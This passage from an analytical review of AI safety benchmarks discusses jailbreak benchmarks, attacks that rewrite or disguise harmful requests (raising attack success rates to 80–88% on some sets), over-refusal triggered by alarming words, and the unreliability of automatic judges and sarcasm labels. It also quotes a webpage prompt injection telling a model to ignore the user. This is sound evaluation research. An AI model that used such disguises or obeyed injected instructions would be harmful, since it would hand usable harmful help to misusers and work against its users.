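The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark varies its prompts, but it favours plain requests as the starting point because they are easier to transform consistently. Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 AILuminate practice prompts on 12 models. They kept prompts that drew an unsafe reply from at least two models, ranked these by how many models had replied safely, and took the top 75 in each category. Two reviewers then picked 24 from each of the 11 categories, for a total of 264 seed prompts, favouring those that were short, direct and grammatically clear.

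The variations come from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Maple and colleagues classify each technique by its main mechanism, using a taxonomy of 17 mechanisms in eight categories. They implemented 12 techniques, at least one from each category, but left one out of the results because the judge could not handle it reliably. They tried several settings for each technique on about 15 separate prompts and kept the settings with the highest attack success rate.

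The benchmark's team keeps records of each technique's origin, classification, settings, code and validation. It publishes only general descriptions, to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training models on the test. Good records also make mistakes easier to find. One of the eight models tested had helped to generate some of the prompts, which broke the benchmark's rules. The team noticed only after the test, kept the results and disclosed the likely bias.

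Each model answers the same request in its plain and altered forms. The ASR gap between the two, which Maple and colleagues call the Resilience Gap, was 7.57 points overall (18.65% on the altered prompts minus 11.08% on the plain ones). Without the plain version, a researcher could not separate the effect of the wording from that of the request.

Because the team chose the most effective settings it found, the gap is weak evidence of how models respond to users who are merely being sarcastic. It is also hard to interpret for three of the eight models, which had a lower ASR on the altered prompts than on the plain ones. They may have recognised the trick or failed to understand the request.

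Altered prompts also made judging harder. On a sample with human labels, the automatic judge rated 16.4% of the unsafe replies as safe and 37.9% of the safe replies as unsafe. The sample was presumably harder than average, because the judge flagged only 18.65% of replies to altered prompts across the whole benchmark, too few for the second error rate to apply there. Still, builders avoid this kind of extra error by keeping requests plain.

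### Style inside the plain prompts

*When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) argues that many supposedly plain prompts already contain style, and that this style inflates the reported attack success rate, making models look less safe than they are. The usual complaint about plain prompts is the opposite, that they make models look too safe.

Xiao and colleagues divided requests into a "style pattern" and a core intent. In "create a list of healthy snacks", the pattern is "create a list of" and the intent is "healthy snacks". They applied this division to seven benchmarks, including AdvBench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and the base prompts of SORRY-Bench. GPT-4o extracted the intent from each harmful prompt, using only words already in the prompt, and a second model checked whether the intent and the full prompt had the same meaning. After dropping the 4% of prompts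 that GPT-4o could not shorten, the researchers had 2,134 pairs of prompts and intents.

They sent both versions to 36 models from seven families. For 32 of the models, the ASR was higher on the full prompt than on the intent alone. A paired t-test, which compares each model with itself, gave p = 0.0002, so chance is a poor explanation. Two other judges produced similar results. The Mistral models showed the largest increases, while the Llama and Gemma models had small increases or even decreases. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, although the effect had no significant correlation with release date or size.

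To look for a cause, Xiao and colleagues measured attention, the weights that govern how much a model draws on each part of its input. For the 35 models whose weights they could inspect, they subtracted the average attention to the intent from the average attention to the style pattern. Models that gave relatively more attention to style tended to have a larger increase in ASR (Spearman rank correlation 0.456, p = 0.006). This moderate correlation does not show that attention causes unsafe replies, and the researchers note that experts disagree about what attention weights reveal.

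A training experiment offers better evidence about causes. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions. In some versions all the instructions asked for lists, and in others they all asked for poems. They then tested each version on harmful requests in several styles. The harmless training raised the ASR in every case, but most sharply when the harmful requests matched the training style, as when a model trained on requests for harmless lists was asked for a harmful one.

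Mixing in instructions without the style pattern reduced the effect. Putting the pattern at the end of the sentence instead of the beginning made little difference, and harmful requests for lists still had a higher attack success rate even when their wording differed from the training data. The model therefore seems to have learned something about lists in general, not just a particular phrase.

The proposed remedy, SafeStyle, adds 50 examples of harmful requests and refusals to the training data, in the same style as the rest. In one test, fine-tuning Llama on 10,000 instructions to write legal documents raised its ASR on harmful requests in that style by 56.7 points with no protection and by 9.6 points with ordinary safety examples, but lowered it by 8.6 points with SafeStyle. Across three models and six styles, SafeStyle had the best overall safety ranking of the methods compared. Another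 method, which restricts how far training can change the opening of a reply, also kept the ASR almost level in the poem tests, but its models improved less at writing in the new style.

### Whether the "style" is style

The patterns in this study are mostly instructions about the form of the reply. Users can be serious or sarcastic whether they ask for a list, a paragraph or no particular format. When a SORRY-Bench prompt asked for an insult that could pass as a joke, GPT-4o kept the mention of a joke in the intent, so both the full and shortened versions contained it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that more nuanced styles remain unexplored.

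The extraction removed content as well as style. In one of the examples used to instruct GPT-4o, the shortened version drops the user's wish not to get caught, and in a HarmBench example it drops a condition about equipment. These details affect what a useful answer would contain. Checking whether the two versions agree in meaning can miss the loss, because a vaguer phrase may still follow from the original.

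The shortened version also seems unlikely to give a model's "true" ASR, as Xiao and colleagues suggest it does. People rarely send a chatbot a bare phrase such as "healthy snacks". Shortening "create a list of ways to quieten a neighbour" to "quieten a neighbour" would remove the instruction to write a list. A fragment without a clear instruction is likely to get a vague reply, which the judge will probably label safe. Some of the measured inflation may therefore come from comparing full requests with phrases that only mention a topic.

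A smaller experiment partly addresses this objection. The researchers hand-picked 50 harmful intents and added each of six patterns to them. The table shows the average change in ASR across the 36 models.

| Requested form | Average change in ASR (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| List | +1.5 |
| Code | +3.5 |
| Legal document | +5.1 |
| Poem | +10.2 |
| News story | +13.4 |
| Shakespearean English | +28.7 |

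Asking for a list turns a fragment into a proper instruction just as asking for a poem does, but it barely changed the ASR, so that change doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. Asking for Shakespearean English, which changes the language of the reply more than the kind of document, had by far the largest effect and raised the ASR of 31 models. This makes it harder to dismiss style as a minor detail, although the user only requested Shakespearean language and did not write in it.

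These results give benchmark builders good reason to separate style from content, but not to ignore style. Xiao and colleagues recommend reporting every result twice, once for the core intent alone and once for that intent combined with a range of common styles. A normal plain request would be a more realistic starting point than a fragment, and the Jailbreak Benchmark already uses such requests.

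Builders could stop at the plain score if style affected all models alike. If a sarcastic tone added five points to every model's ASR, a ranking based on plain requests would still put the models in the right order. Neither study reports results for sarcasm or joking, but the effects they measured differed between models. Requested formats affected Mistral models more than Llama models, and the Jailbreak Benchmark's tricks raised the ASR of small models while lowering that of three large ones. A company choosing between two models on their plain scores could therefore pick the one that does worse when users phrase things differently.

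## The case that plain requests make models look safer than they are

Xiao and colleagues think that the wording of plain prompts makes models look less safe than they are. Other researchers argue the reverse. On their view, a low attack success rate (ASR) on plain requests flatters a model, because the model may only have learned to recognise how such requests are worded. The argument runs like this:

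1. Developers train models to refuse by showing them blunt harmful requests, and benchmark builders write their prompts in the same blunt way.
2. A model trained like this learns, at least in part, to refuse the wording.
3. A low ASR on the benchmark therefore shows that the model recognises familiar phrases, and the model may still fail when someone pursues the same harmful aim in other words.

If this is right, sarcasm could lead models both to answer harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. Sarcastic speakers often avoid naming what they want, so a harmful request might contain none of the words a model has learned to refuse. A tenant who writes "I could murder my landlord" might get a refusal when he only wants help with a letter about the boiler.

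### Mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, named the underlying idea mismatched generalisation. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Developers later give it safety training on a smaller and less varied set of examples. The model therefore understands many kinds of request that its safety training never covered, and it may answer those without refusing. For instance, a model might have read millions of sarcastic posts during pretraining, but hardly any sarcastic requests followed by a refusal.

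Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve the problem. In their tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow requests written in a common text encoding. GPT-4 could, but it refused harmful requests less reliably in that encoding than in plain English. As models learn to understand more ways of communicating, safety training has more to cover.

They described a separate weakness, which they called competing objectives. Developers train models to follow instructions and continue text naturally as well as to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can put these goals in conflict even when its language is familiar.

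Their evidence for both ideas was indirect because they had no access to the training data of the commercial models they tested. Mismatched generalisation has nevertheless become a standard explanation. The benchmark *SG-Bench* (2024) is built on the view that safety training cannot cover every type of prompt, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes safety training as prone to overfitting the patterns in its limited data. We cannot infer from this explanation how unfamiliar a style must be before refusals weaken. A sarcastic sentence uses ordinary words and grammar, so it is much closer to an ordinary request than encoded text is.

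### What models learn from refusals

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trained models to test whether they learn to refuse particular wording. They started with an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses anything, and fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals. They also had GPT-4o turn the same requests into harmless ones, keeping as much of the original text as possible. For example, a request about burgling a filing cabinet became a question about opening one legally and securely. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions in three stages, moving further from the training text each time.

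The table shows how often the model refused these harmless prompts.

| Harmless prompts | Before training | After training on refusals only | After training on refusals and helpful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the training text | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Lightly reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Reworded more heavily | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Furthest from the training text | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

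The middle column is weak evidence, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything. In the more informative last column, refusals fell from 71% to 45% as the prompts moved away from the training text, as one would expect if the model had learned the wording. But the most distant versions also left out some of the objects and events in the originals, so the topic changed along with the wording.

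Other results suggest that the training was crude. A version trained with about 22,000 general examples of helpful replies still refused 96% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. When Xue and colleagues replaced those examples with only 248 based on the harmless versions, refusals of the maths problems fell to 1%, but the ASR on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. All these figures are approximate because Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases.

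Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, found a similar pattern in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They followed one model through reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies. During the first 40 training steps, the reward rose quickly while the model came to depend on the standard formatting that surrounds a user's message. Between steps 40 and 100 that dependence shrank, but over-refusal kept rising, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a shift towards reacting to sensitive keywords. By then the reward was close to its maximum, so the model had little to gain from learning to judge what users intended.

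The keyword problem seems at least partly fixable. Liu and colleagues added harmless requests containing the sensitive words to the training data and penalised the model for refusing them. Combined with a measure against the formatting problem, this cut over-refusal by more than 58% in tests on 7- and 14-billion-parameter models.

These experiments show that narrow refusal training can teach a model to react to wording. They are weaker evidence about the leading commercial models, whose developers have much larger and more varied training sets.

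### An audit of AdvBench and HarmBench

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined the part of the argument that concerns benchmarks. Both work for Labelbox, which sells data to AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in finding free public datasets inadequate.

They first measured repetition by computing an embedding of each prompt, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing every pair of prompts within a dataset. A prompt counted as unique if its similarity to every other prompt was below a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 84% unique against 96.5% for its own GSM8K sample.

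AdvBench has many near-duplicates, but fewer than 89% of its prompts are redundant, because one close match is enough to stop a prompt from counting as unique. A dataset made up entirely of pairs would score zero even though half its prompts were worth keeping. For their own tests, Golchin and Wetter used a similarity threshold of 0.9 and kept one prompt from each group of duplicates, which left 207 of the 520.

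Golchin and Wetter then looked at which words and phrases recur. Many are what they call triggering cues, expressions with obviously negative or sensitive connotations, such as "without getting caught". They argue that even unskilled wrongdoers rarely write so openly. This is plausible for people who expect a refusal, but Golchin and Wetter did not compare the prompts with messages from real cases of misuse. MLCommons took a different view of users and wrote half of AILuminate to imitate naive people asking directly.

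The audit also does not directly show the first step of the argument, that safety training overlaps with benchmarks. Golchin and Wetter infer that developers "likely" rely on similar cues in their internal tests and safety training, because rewriting public prompts works against so many companies' models. They did not examine any company's training data.

### Plain prompts compared with rewritten ones

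To see how much the cues mattered, Golchin and Wetter sent the prompts with and without them to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They repeated the test on StrongREJECT, with Claude Sonnet 4 in place of 3.7. Galisai and colleagues made a similar comparison for the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, sending its 7,047 items to 31 mostly newer models.

| Source of the plain prompts | Models | ASR, plain | ASR, rewritten | ASR gap (points) |
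|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 10 | 3.86% | 87.54% | 83.68 |
| HarmBench | 10 | 10.55% | 79.10% | 68.55 |
| StrongREJECT | 10 | 3.54% | 88.06% | 84.52 |
| AILuminate (Adversarial Humanities Benchmark) | 31 | 3.84% | 55.14% | 51.30 |

In Golchin and Wetter's tests, every model had an ASR above 70% on every rewritten set. GPT-4o went from 0% to 81% on AdvBench.

The flaws in these measurements are too small to explain gaps of this size. Golchin and Wetter used GPT-5.1 both to rewrite the prompts and to judge the replies, and gave it different judging instructions for the plain and rewritten versions. On a sample of 100 replies, GPT-5.1's safety verdicts matched the majority view of three human experts 90% of the time. Errors at that rate could shift a result by several points, but could not explain the difference between 4% and 88%. Galisai and colleagues used three open-weight models as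 judges and told them to label doubtful replies unsafe, which probably raised the study's figures somewhat.

The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark also found large differences between companies. On the rewritten prompts, Anthropic's models had an ASR of 16.7% and MiniMax's had 29.2%. OpenAI's and Qwen's were both at about 42%, and those of several other companies were above 65%. Individual models ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

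These differences count against the strongest version of the argument. If safety training taught models only to recognise familiar phrases, all of them should have failed badly on unfamiliar ones. The ASR for Anthropic's models rose by only 14 points, so much of what they had learned carried over.

The same results support the narrower claim that plain scores can hide important differences. Moonshot AI had the largest rise, 72.5 points, and its only model in the test reached 74.1% on the rewritten prompts. Subtracting each company's rise from its rewritten score gives a plain ASR of about 3% for Anthropic and 2% for Moonshot, so a buyer who saw only the plain results would have thought the two about equally safe.

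### One alarming word in a harmless request

If models react to wording, they should also refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested this in *Which Words a Model Fears* on eight open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless prompts that the models tended to refuse, replaced one word in each with a less alarming synonym, and collected ten replies to each version. The change is like asking how to "close" a frozen program instead of how to "kill" it.

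Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word instead changed refusals by at most 2 points, so editing alone did not cause the drop.

However, some of the synonyms changed the meaning. Zhang and colleagues used a separate model to check whether each edited prompt still made the same request, and only 61% passed. With a second, more lenient model, 79% passed. Among the prompts that passed the first check, refusals fell by 2 to 16 points. That is a better estimate of the effect of wording alone, although no human checked the meanings.

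Adding an irrelevant word had an even clearer effect. Zhang and colleagues took 130 requests that all eight models had answered at least some of the time and added an unrelated, alarming word to the end of each. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 points. Qwen3.5-4B refused more often even on prompts where it could reliably identify the out-of-place word in a separate chat.

Words that describe a style had the opposite effect. Adding "sarcastically" to harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse lowered refusals by 69 points compared with adding a neutral word. The model treated the word as an instruction to write a sarcastic reply, so the result does not show how it would respond to a sarcastic user.

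Together, the results are good evidence that wording affects refusals in these models. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the results do not show that safety training is the cause, because the researchers did not compare models before and after that training.

### Style or disguise

The main objection to the large gaps is that the rewritten prompts differ from the originals in more than style. Golchin and Wetter's versions move the request out of its real-world setting, and those in the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark give the model a different task. Someone who rewrites a request in these ways is disguising it, which is very different from joking with a chatbot or writing to it casually. On this view, the gaps measure how well disguises work and reveal little about ordinary ways of speaking.

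Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, offer a way to make the objection precise. They treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of how often a model would fail on some population of requests. Comparing two ASRs is meaningful if both populations are relevant to the claim and the tests measure each one accurately. The paper likens a failure of the first condition to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Even if both figures are accurate, their difference does not show which treatment is better.

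Plain and disguised requests can pass this test or fail it, depending on the claim. The gap is relevant to the claim that a determined attacker can get harmful help from a model with a good plain score. It is much less relevant to the claim that a change of tone would have the same effect, because the two sets of prompts differ in other ways:

ASR gap = effect of the new wording + effect of the new setting or task

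Neither study separates the two terms. Galisai and colleagues say that their benchmark exploits competing objectives as well as mismatched generalisation, so unfamiliar language cannot account for all 51 points.

Removing cue words can change what a person is asking for. "Without getting caught" is a cue in Golchin and Wetter's terms, but it is also evidence that the writer is planning something wrong. When Zhang and colleagues deleted phrases like this, their first checking model classified no more than 13% of the shortened prompts as the same request. For about a quarter of the harmful prompts they tried to edit, they found no synonym that kept the meaning and lacked a harmful association. A model that reacts to such words is often reacting to the meaning as well.

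Golchin and Wetter answer that they preserved the harmful goal. Their judge compared each reply with the original request and counted the reply as a failure only if it was unsafe and its details would be usable in the real world. In the first round of rewriting, the judge rated 98% to almost 100% of replies as usable, depending on the dataset. Galisai and colleagues also say they kept the harmful goal fixed, but their judges saw only the reply and could not check whether it served that goal.

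This answers one version of the objection. If a reply gives someone usable help with a crime, it matters little that the prompt was framed as something else. Models with very low scores on plain prompts did give such help, and people who want to misuse them have good reason to disguise their requests. Golchin and Wetter are right that plain prompts overstate how well these models resist such users.

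The answer does not show that wording caused the failures, because examining the reply does not reveal which change to the prompt produced it. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who also replaced single words in harmful prompts. Refusals fell by 1 to 11 points among the edits that their first checking model classed as the same request. Across all the edits, the share of harmful replies rose by no more than 4 points. One word is a small change and the models were fairly small, so a complete change of style could well have a larger effect. Still, these figures are far below 50 or 80 points, and it would be a mistake to expect gaps that large from sarcasm or slang.

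A cleaner test would hold one part of the request constant while changing another. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) keeps the task the same and varies the user's intent. Each set contains a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of a request, along with four paraphrases of the ambiguous one. For instance, a question about door locks could come from a trainee locksmith, from someone who gives no reason, or from someone who wants to get into a neighbour's flat. A model that tracks intent should respond differently to the three versions but similarly to the paraphrases. If one of those paraphrases were sarcastic, the same design would show whether sarcasm changed the reply when the task and the apparent intent stayed the same.

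## The case that sarcasm and humour cannot yet be tested reliably

A third explanation for why benchmarks leave out sarcasm and humour is that builders can't yet test them reliably. In a test like *OpenSafeIntent*, a sarcastic paraphrase would work only if it made the same request as the plain version and the judge scored replies to both with equal accuracy. On this view, builders can't yet count on either condition, so adding these styles now would produce scores that look precise but mean little. The evidence comes from research on how people recognise sarcasm and from tests of automatic judges.

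### When the rewrite asks for something else

Someone trying to make the request about the neighbour's loud music sarcastic could write any of these:

| Sarcastic version | What the words ask for |
|---|---|
| How do I persuade my neighbour to play his music even louder? I was in danger of falling asleep. | Advice on getting more noise |
| Another free concert at 3 a.m. Lucky me. | Nothing |
| My neighbour is treating us to another free concert. How do I get him to turn it down? | Advice on getting less noise |

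SORRY-Bench's scoring doesn't distinguish misunderstanding from refusal. It would count a model as having refused if it took the first version literally and recommended bigger speakers, or if it answered the second with sympathy, although sympathy is a good response to someone who has asked for nothing. With a harmful request, the same inversion could even produce a sentence that literally asks for something harmless.

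The third version is easy to score because the request is unchanged, but the sarcasm is now only an addition to it. A test built from such prompts would usefully measure whether a sour remark beside a request changes the reply, but not how models handle requests that are themselves sarcastic.

Automatic checks are a poor safeguard here. *Sarcasm SIGN* (2017), a study of translating sarcastic tweets into plain English, includes the example "How I love Mondays". Changing "love" to "hate" gives the intended meaning. The two sentences share three of their five distinct words (a Jaccard index of 60%), but their literal meanings are opposite, so a check that compares literal meanings would reject this correct translation.

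People don't restate sarcasm consistently. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users to reword their own sarcastic tweets plainly. One user had asked a company whether all its drivers take a course in tailgating. The plain version asked the company to make its drivers stop tailgating, so a question about training became a request for action. Another user had thanked an author for being so entertaining at a book signing. In the plain version, the user was furious at being embarrassed in front of a large audience, which no stranger could have worked out from the tweet.

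Humour, such as the dancing goldfish in the neighbour's case, is easier than sarcasm to add without changing the request. A joke may raise doubts about whether the user is serious, but the judge still knows what a helpful answer would contain. Changed meaning is therefore a much better reason for leaving out sarcasm than for leaving out jokes.

### Intended and perceived sarcasm

A benchmark builder who has written a good sarcastic prompt still has to find out which readers recognise the sarcasm. Oprea and Magdy distinguish intended sarcasm, where the writer means a remark sarcastically, from perceived sarcasm, where the audience takes it that way. They collected 777 tweets whose writers considered them sarcastic and 3,707 whose writers did not. Three other people then labelled each tweet in a test portion of the collection, and the majority view became the tweet's perceived label.

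The majority missed 26 (30%) of the 87 test tweets that their authors meant sarcastically. It also took 50 tweets to be sarcastic that their authors had not meant that way, which was 45% of the 111 it judged sarcastic.

The two sets of labels still matched on 83% of the tweets, because most tweets were plainly not sarcastic. Two people labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed on 66%. Researchers allow for this with Cohen's kappa:

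κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here kappa is (0.83 − 0.66) ÷ (1 − 0.66), or about 0.5. Kappa between pairs of annotators was even lower, at 0.36 to 0.39, although Oprea and Magdy had matched them by country and gender. By contrast, Islam and colleagues report a kappa of 0.915 between the two people who sorted BanglaSafe prompts by register, so readers can recognise register, and any difficulty in testing it has another cause.

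Other collections show similar trouble with sarcasm. For *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017), five to seven people labelled each exchange from a set of online debates. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2024) introduces a new collection and reviews several earlier ones.

| Material | Measure | Agreement on sarcasm |
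|---|---|---|
| Tweets (Oprea and Magdy) | Cohen's kappa | 0.36 to 0.39 |
| Television scenes (MUStARD) | Kappa | 0.23 for most scenes, 0.59 for the rest |
| Online debates (*Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues*) | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.23 |
| Replies to imagined situations (Jang and Frassinelli) | Kendall's W | 0.46 and 0.56, in two rounds |
| Posts from debate sites (Sarcasm Corpus V2) | Raw agreement | 80%, in one of three subsets |

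The figures aren't interchangeable, because alpha and kappa allow for chance agreement, the 80% does not, and Kendall's W measures how similarly people rank a set of items. The debates offer the clearest comparison, because the annotators also labelled whether one person was disagreeing with another. Alpha for that label was 0.68, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the 0.23.

Giving readers more context does not remove the disagreement. Jang and Frassinelli asked people to imagine situations involving an acquaintance called Steve and to type what they would say. In one, Steve gives a watering can as a birthday present to someone who owns no plants. The writers then rated how sarcastic their own replies were on a six-point scale, and several observers who saw the situation rated the replies too. The writers considered 31% of the replies sarcastic and the observers 34%, but the observers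 agreed only moderately with one another about individual replies.

Annotators disagree partly because they require different amounts of evidence before marking something as sarcastic. The three annotators for *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a Yoruba collection, said they had noticed the same signs of sarcasm, yet they marked 31%, 41% and 46% of the items as sarcastic. Familiarity with the speaker also matters. In *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019), Oprea and Magdy found that people's earlier tweets helped predict when they intended sarcasm, but not when outsiders perceived it. A benchmark prompt normally includes no such history, so the model has only the context an outsider would have.

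Keeping only the prompts that nearly every reader recognises as sarcastic would limit a benchmark to the most obvious sarcasm, which might make models look better at handling sarcasm than they are. If builders also keep the doubtful prompts, a model that takes one literally may be doing what a sensible person would do. Having another model label the prompts would not remove this doubt. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025), GPT-4o scored 67% against human labels on macro-F1, a measure that gives the sarcastic and sincere classes equal weight. Newer models may well do better, but they would still be matching labels that people dispute.

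Recording annotators' disagreement is more promising. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, ran a competition in which systems had to predict either the distribution of a group's judgements or each annotator's judgement. In one item, Steve says "hi!" and the other person says "hi" back. Four observers rated the reply 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a six-point scale of sarcasm. A safety benchmark could attach similar ratings to its prompts and report the attack success rate (ASR) separately for clear and doubtful sarcasm.

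A reliable benchmark would also need more than one kind of sarcasm. Jang and Frassinelli found aggressive sarcasm on debate sites, friendly mockery in television scenes and a lot of self-mockery in tweets. Most classifiers they trained on one collection did poorly on the others. Those were small, older models, but the variety of sarcasm is a problem for anyone who plans to add a single "sarcastic" version of each request.

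### What a pass/fail label hides

Sarcastic speakers are not quite asserting or asking what their words literally mean. The same is true of people quoting someone else, and Sperber and Wilson's echoic account of irony began from the distinction between using words and mentioning them. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that safety tests often lose this distinction when they score each reply only as pass or fail.

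In one of Reynolds's examples, a user asks the model to summarise a webpage that contains an order to ignore the user and output the word BLUE. The model should report the order without obeying it, but should output BLUE if the user gives the order directly. From a bare "fail" on the webpage item, a reader can't tell whether the model mistook a quotation for a command or was just bad at summarising.

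Reynolds therefore labels several things separately, including whether the model completed the task, whether it followed the policy, whether it refused, and what went wrong. In one test, a model refused to disclose a protected code but repeated the code while explaining its refusal. A sarcastic reply could similarly mock a request for harmful advice while supplying the advice.

The trial accompanying this framework has 18 items in nine pairs, all with harmless content. Reynolds lists jokes among the ways people frame requests, but none of the items contains a joke. Three fairly small models answered every item, producing 54 outputs. Reynolds rated 36 as full successes, 11 as partial successes and 7 as failures.

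It can be hard to tell whether a model answered badly or the question was flawed. One test item gave two conflicting colour instructions and then told the model to follow "the previous instruction". Reynolds had expected a good model to point out the ambiguity, but two models output one colour and the third output the other. Reynolds now treats the item as needing review, because choosing one of the available readings doesn't prove inability. Many sarcastic prompts would raise the same doubt.

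A model acting as judge also performed poorly. Even when given the expected behaviour, it recognised none of the 11 partial successes and only 3 of the 7 policy breaches. Reynolds then tried two other judges and ran all three with and without the expected behaviour. None of the six combinations identified more than 2 of the partial successes. The best judge on overall task success matched Reynolds's labels 78% of the time but never used the "partial" label.

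These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions about models or judges. Three answers to the same item are not independent, so the uncertainty depends mostly on the 18 items and less on the 54 outputs. For task success, kappa between the first judge and Reynolds was 0.26, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.54, which ranges from slightly worse than chance to what many researchers would call moderate agreement. Reynolds also wrote every item and every human label alone. Each pair changes the model's task along with the feature under test. Reynolds presents the work as mainly methodological. It shows that a tester can keep these labels separate, but not how often a pass/fail score misleads.

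### Judges and the style of a reply

A joking request may get a joking answer, so the judge also has to assess replies in different styles. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open judges on 100 replies, half of them unsafe. A model rewrote the replies as bullet points, news reports and stories. People who labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting hardly changed which replies were harmful.

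The judges handled bullet points about as well as the originals. Stories caused more trouble, as the number of unsafe replies that each judge missed makes clear:

| Judge | Missed in original form, of 50 | Missed as stories, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 6 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 35 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 2 | 1 |

There were only 50 unsafe replies, so each one counts for 2 percentage points, and chance could account for part of WildGuard's change. The 12 extra misses by HarmBench's judge are less likely to be due to chance. LLaMA Guard 3 missed no more unsafe replies than before, but it wrongly flagged 9 of the 50 safe stories, up from 6.

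Rewriting a whole reply can blur its details as well as change its tone. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, September 2026) avoided this by leaving the replies untouched and adding a fixed piece of text, a "wrapper", before or after each one. The study used 300 harmful replies, 300 refusals, nine wrappers and eight judges. Five wrappers added only tone, such as a disclaimer or moralising. The other four added a claim, such as a refusal placed before a harmful reply.

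For each judge and wrapper, Zhou and colleagues took the replies that the judge had labelled correctly and counted how many verdicts flipped once the wrapper was there. They also measured how often most judges contradicted themselves on an identical reply, since a smaller effect than that would be indistinguishable from noise. One of the eight judges merely searches for stock refusal phrases. The other seven gave these results:

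| Judge | Flips from its most effective tone-only wrapper | Flips from an opening refusal | Self-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 4.8% | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, stricter instructions | 2.3% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 3.6% | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.7% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
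| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The highest average flip rate across all five tone-only wrappers was 2.1%, for GPT-4o-mini with general instructions. The individual tone-only effects are less certain than the average suggests, since none of those that made a judge more lenient remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Some wrappers made judges stricter. By contrast, the 19.9% represents 58 of 291 harmful replies, and most of those flips persisted when the researchers took the majority of three verdicts.

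Two people checked a sample of 100 flips and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. However, none of the wrappers was sarcastic or funny, and a sentence outside a reply is a milder change than sarcasm running through it. The study is probably more reliable evidence of how ordinary changes of tone affect a judge than of how sarcasm would.

Judges also disagree with one another even without a wrapper. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) compared two widely used judges on more than five million replies. The attack success rate differed between the judges by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models.

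BanglaSafe used Claude Opus 4.7, with a detailed rubric, to judge replies to prompts in different registers, and two native Bengali speakers labelled 300 replies for comparison. When replies were labelled simply safe or unsafe, the judge's agreement (kappa) was 0.666 with one speaker and 0.557 with the other. The speakers' agreement with each other was only 0.586, so the judge did about as well as could reasonably be expected. The speakers' agreement fell to 0.286 when they used all four of BanglaSafe's labels, which separate partially harmful replies from fully harmful ones.

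Islam and colleagues then compared the judge with two guard models. The judge's agreement (kappa) was 0.667 with gpt-oss-safeguard and 0.014 with Llama Guard 4, almost exactly what chance would produce. They attribute the low agreement to different thresholds. Llama Guard 4 marked 15.4% of replies unsafe, close to the 15.8% that the judge marked fully harmful, but the comparison also counted partial replies as unsafe.

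A stricter threshold cannot be the whole explanation. Given the overall rates in the study, kappa would have been about 0.27 if Llama Guard 4 had flagged only replies that the judge also rated unsafe. It must therefore have flagged many replies that the judge passed. The comparison doesn't show whether Llama Guard 4 or the judge was right about these replies, because Islam and colleagues measured the guard models against the judge, not against people.

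### How a judge's errors change the score

Suppose a model's true ASR is p. The judge catches a share s of the unsafe replies and correctly passes a share t of the safe ones. The published score will then be, on average:

observed ASR = s·p + (1 − t)(1 − p)

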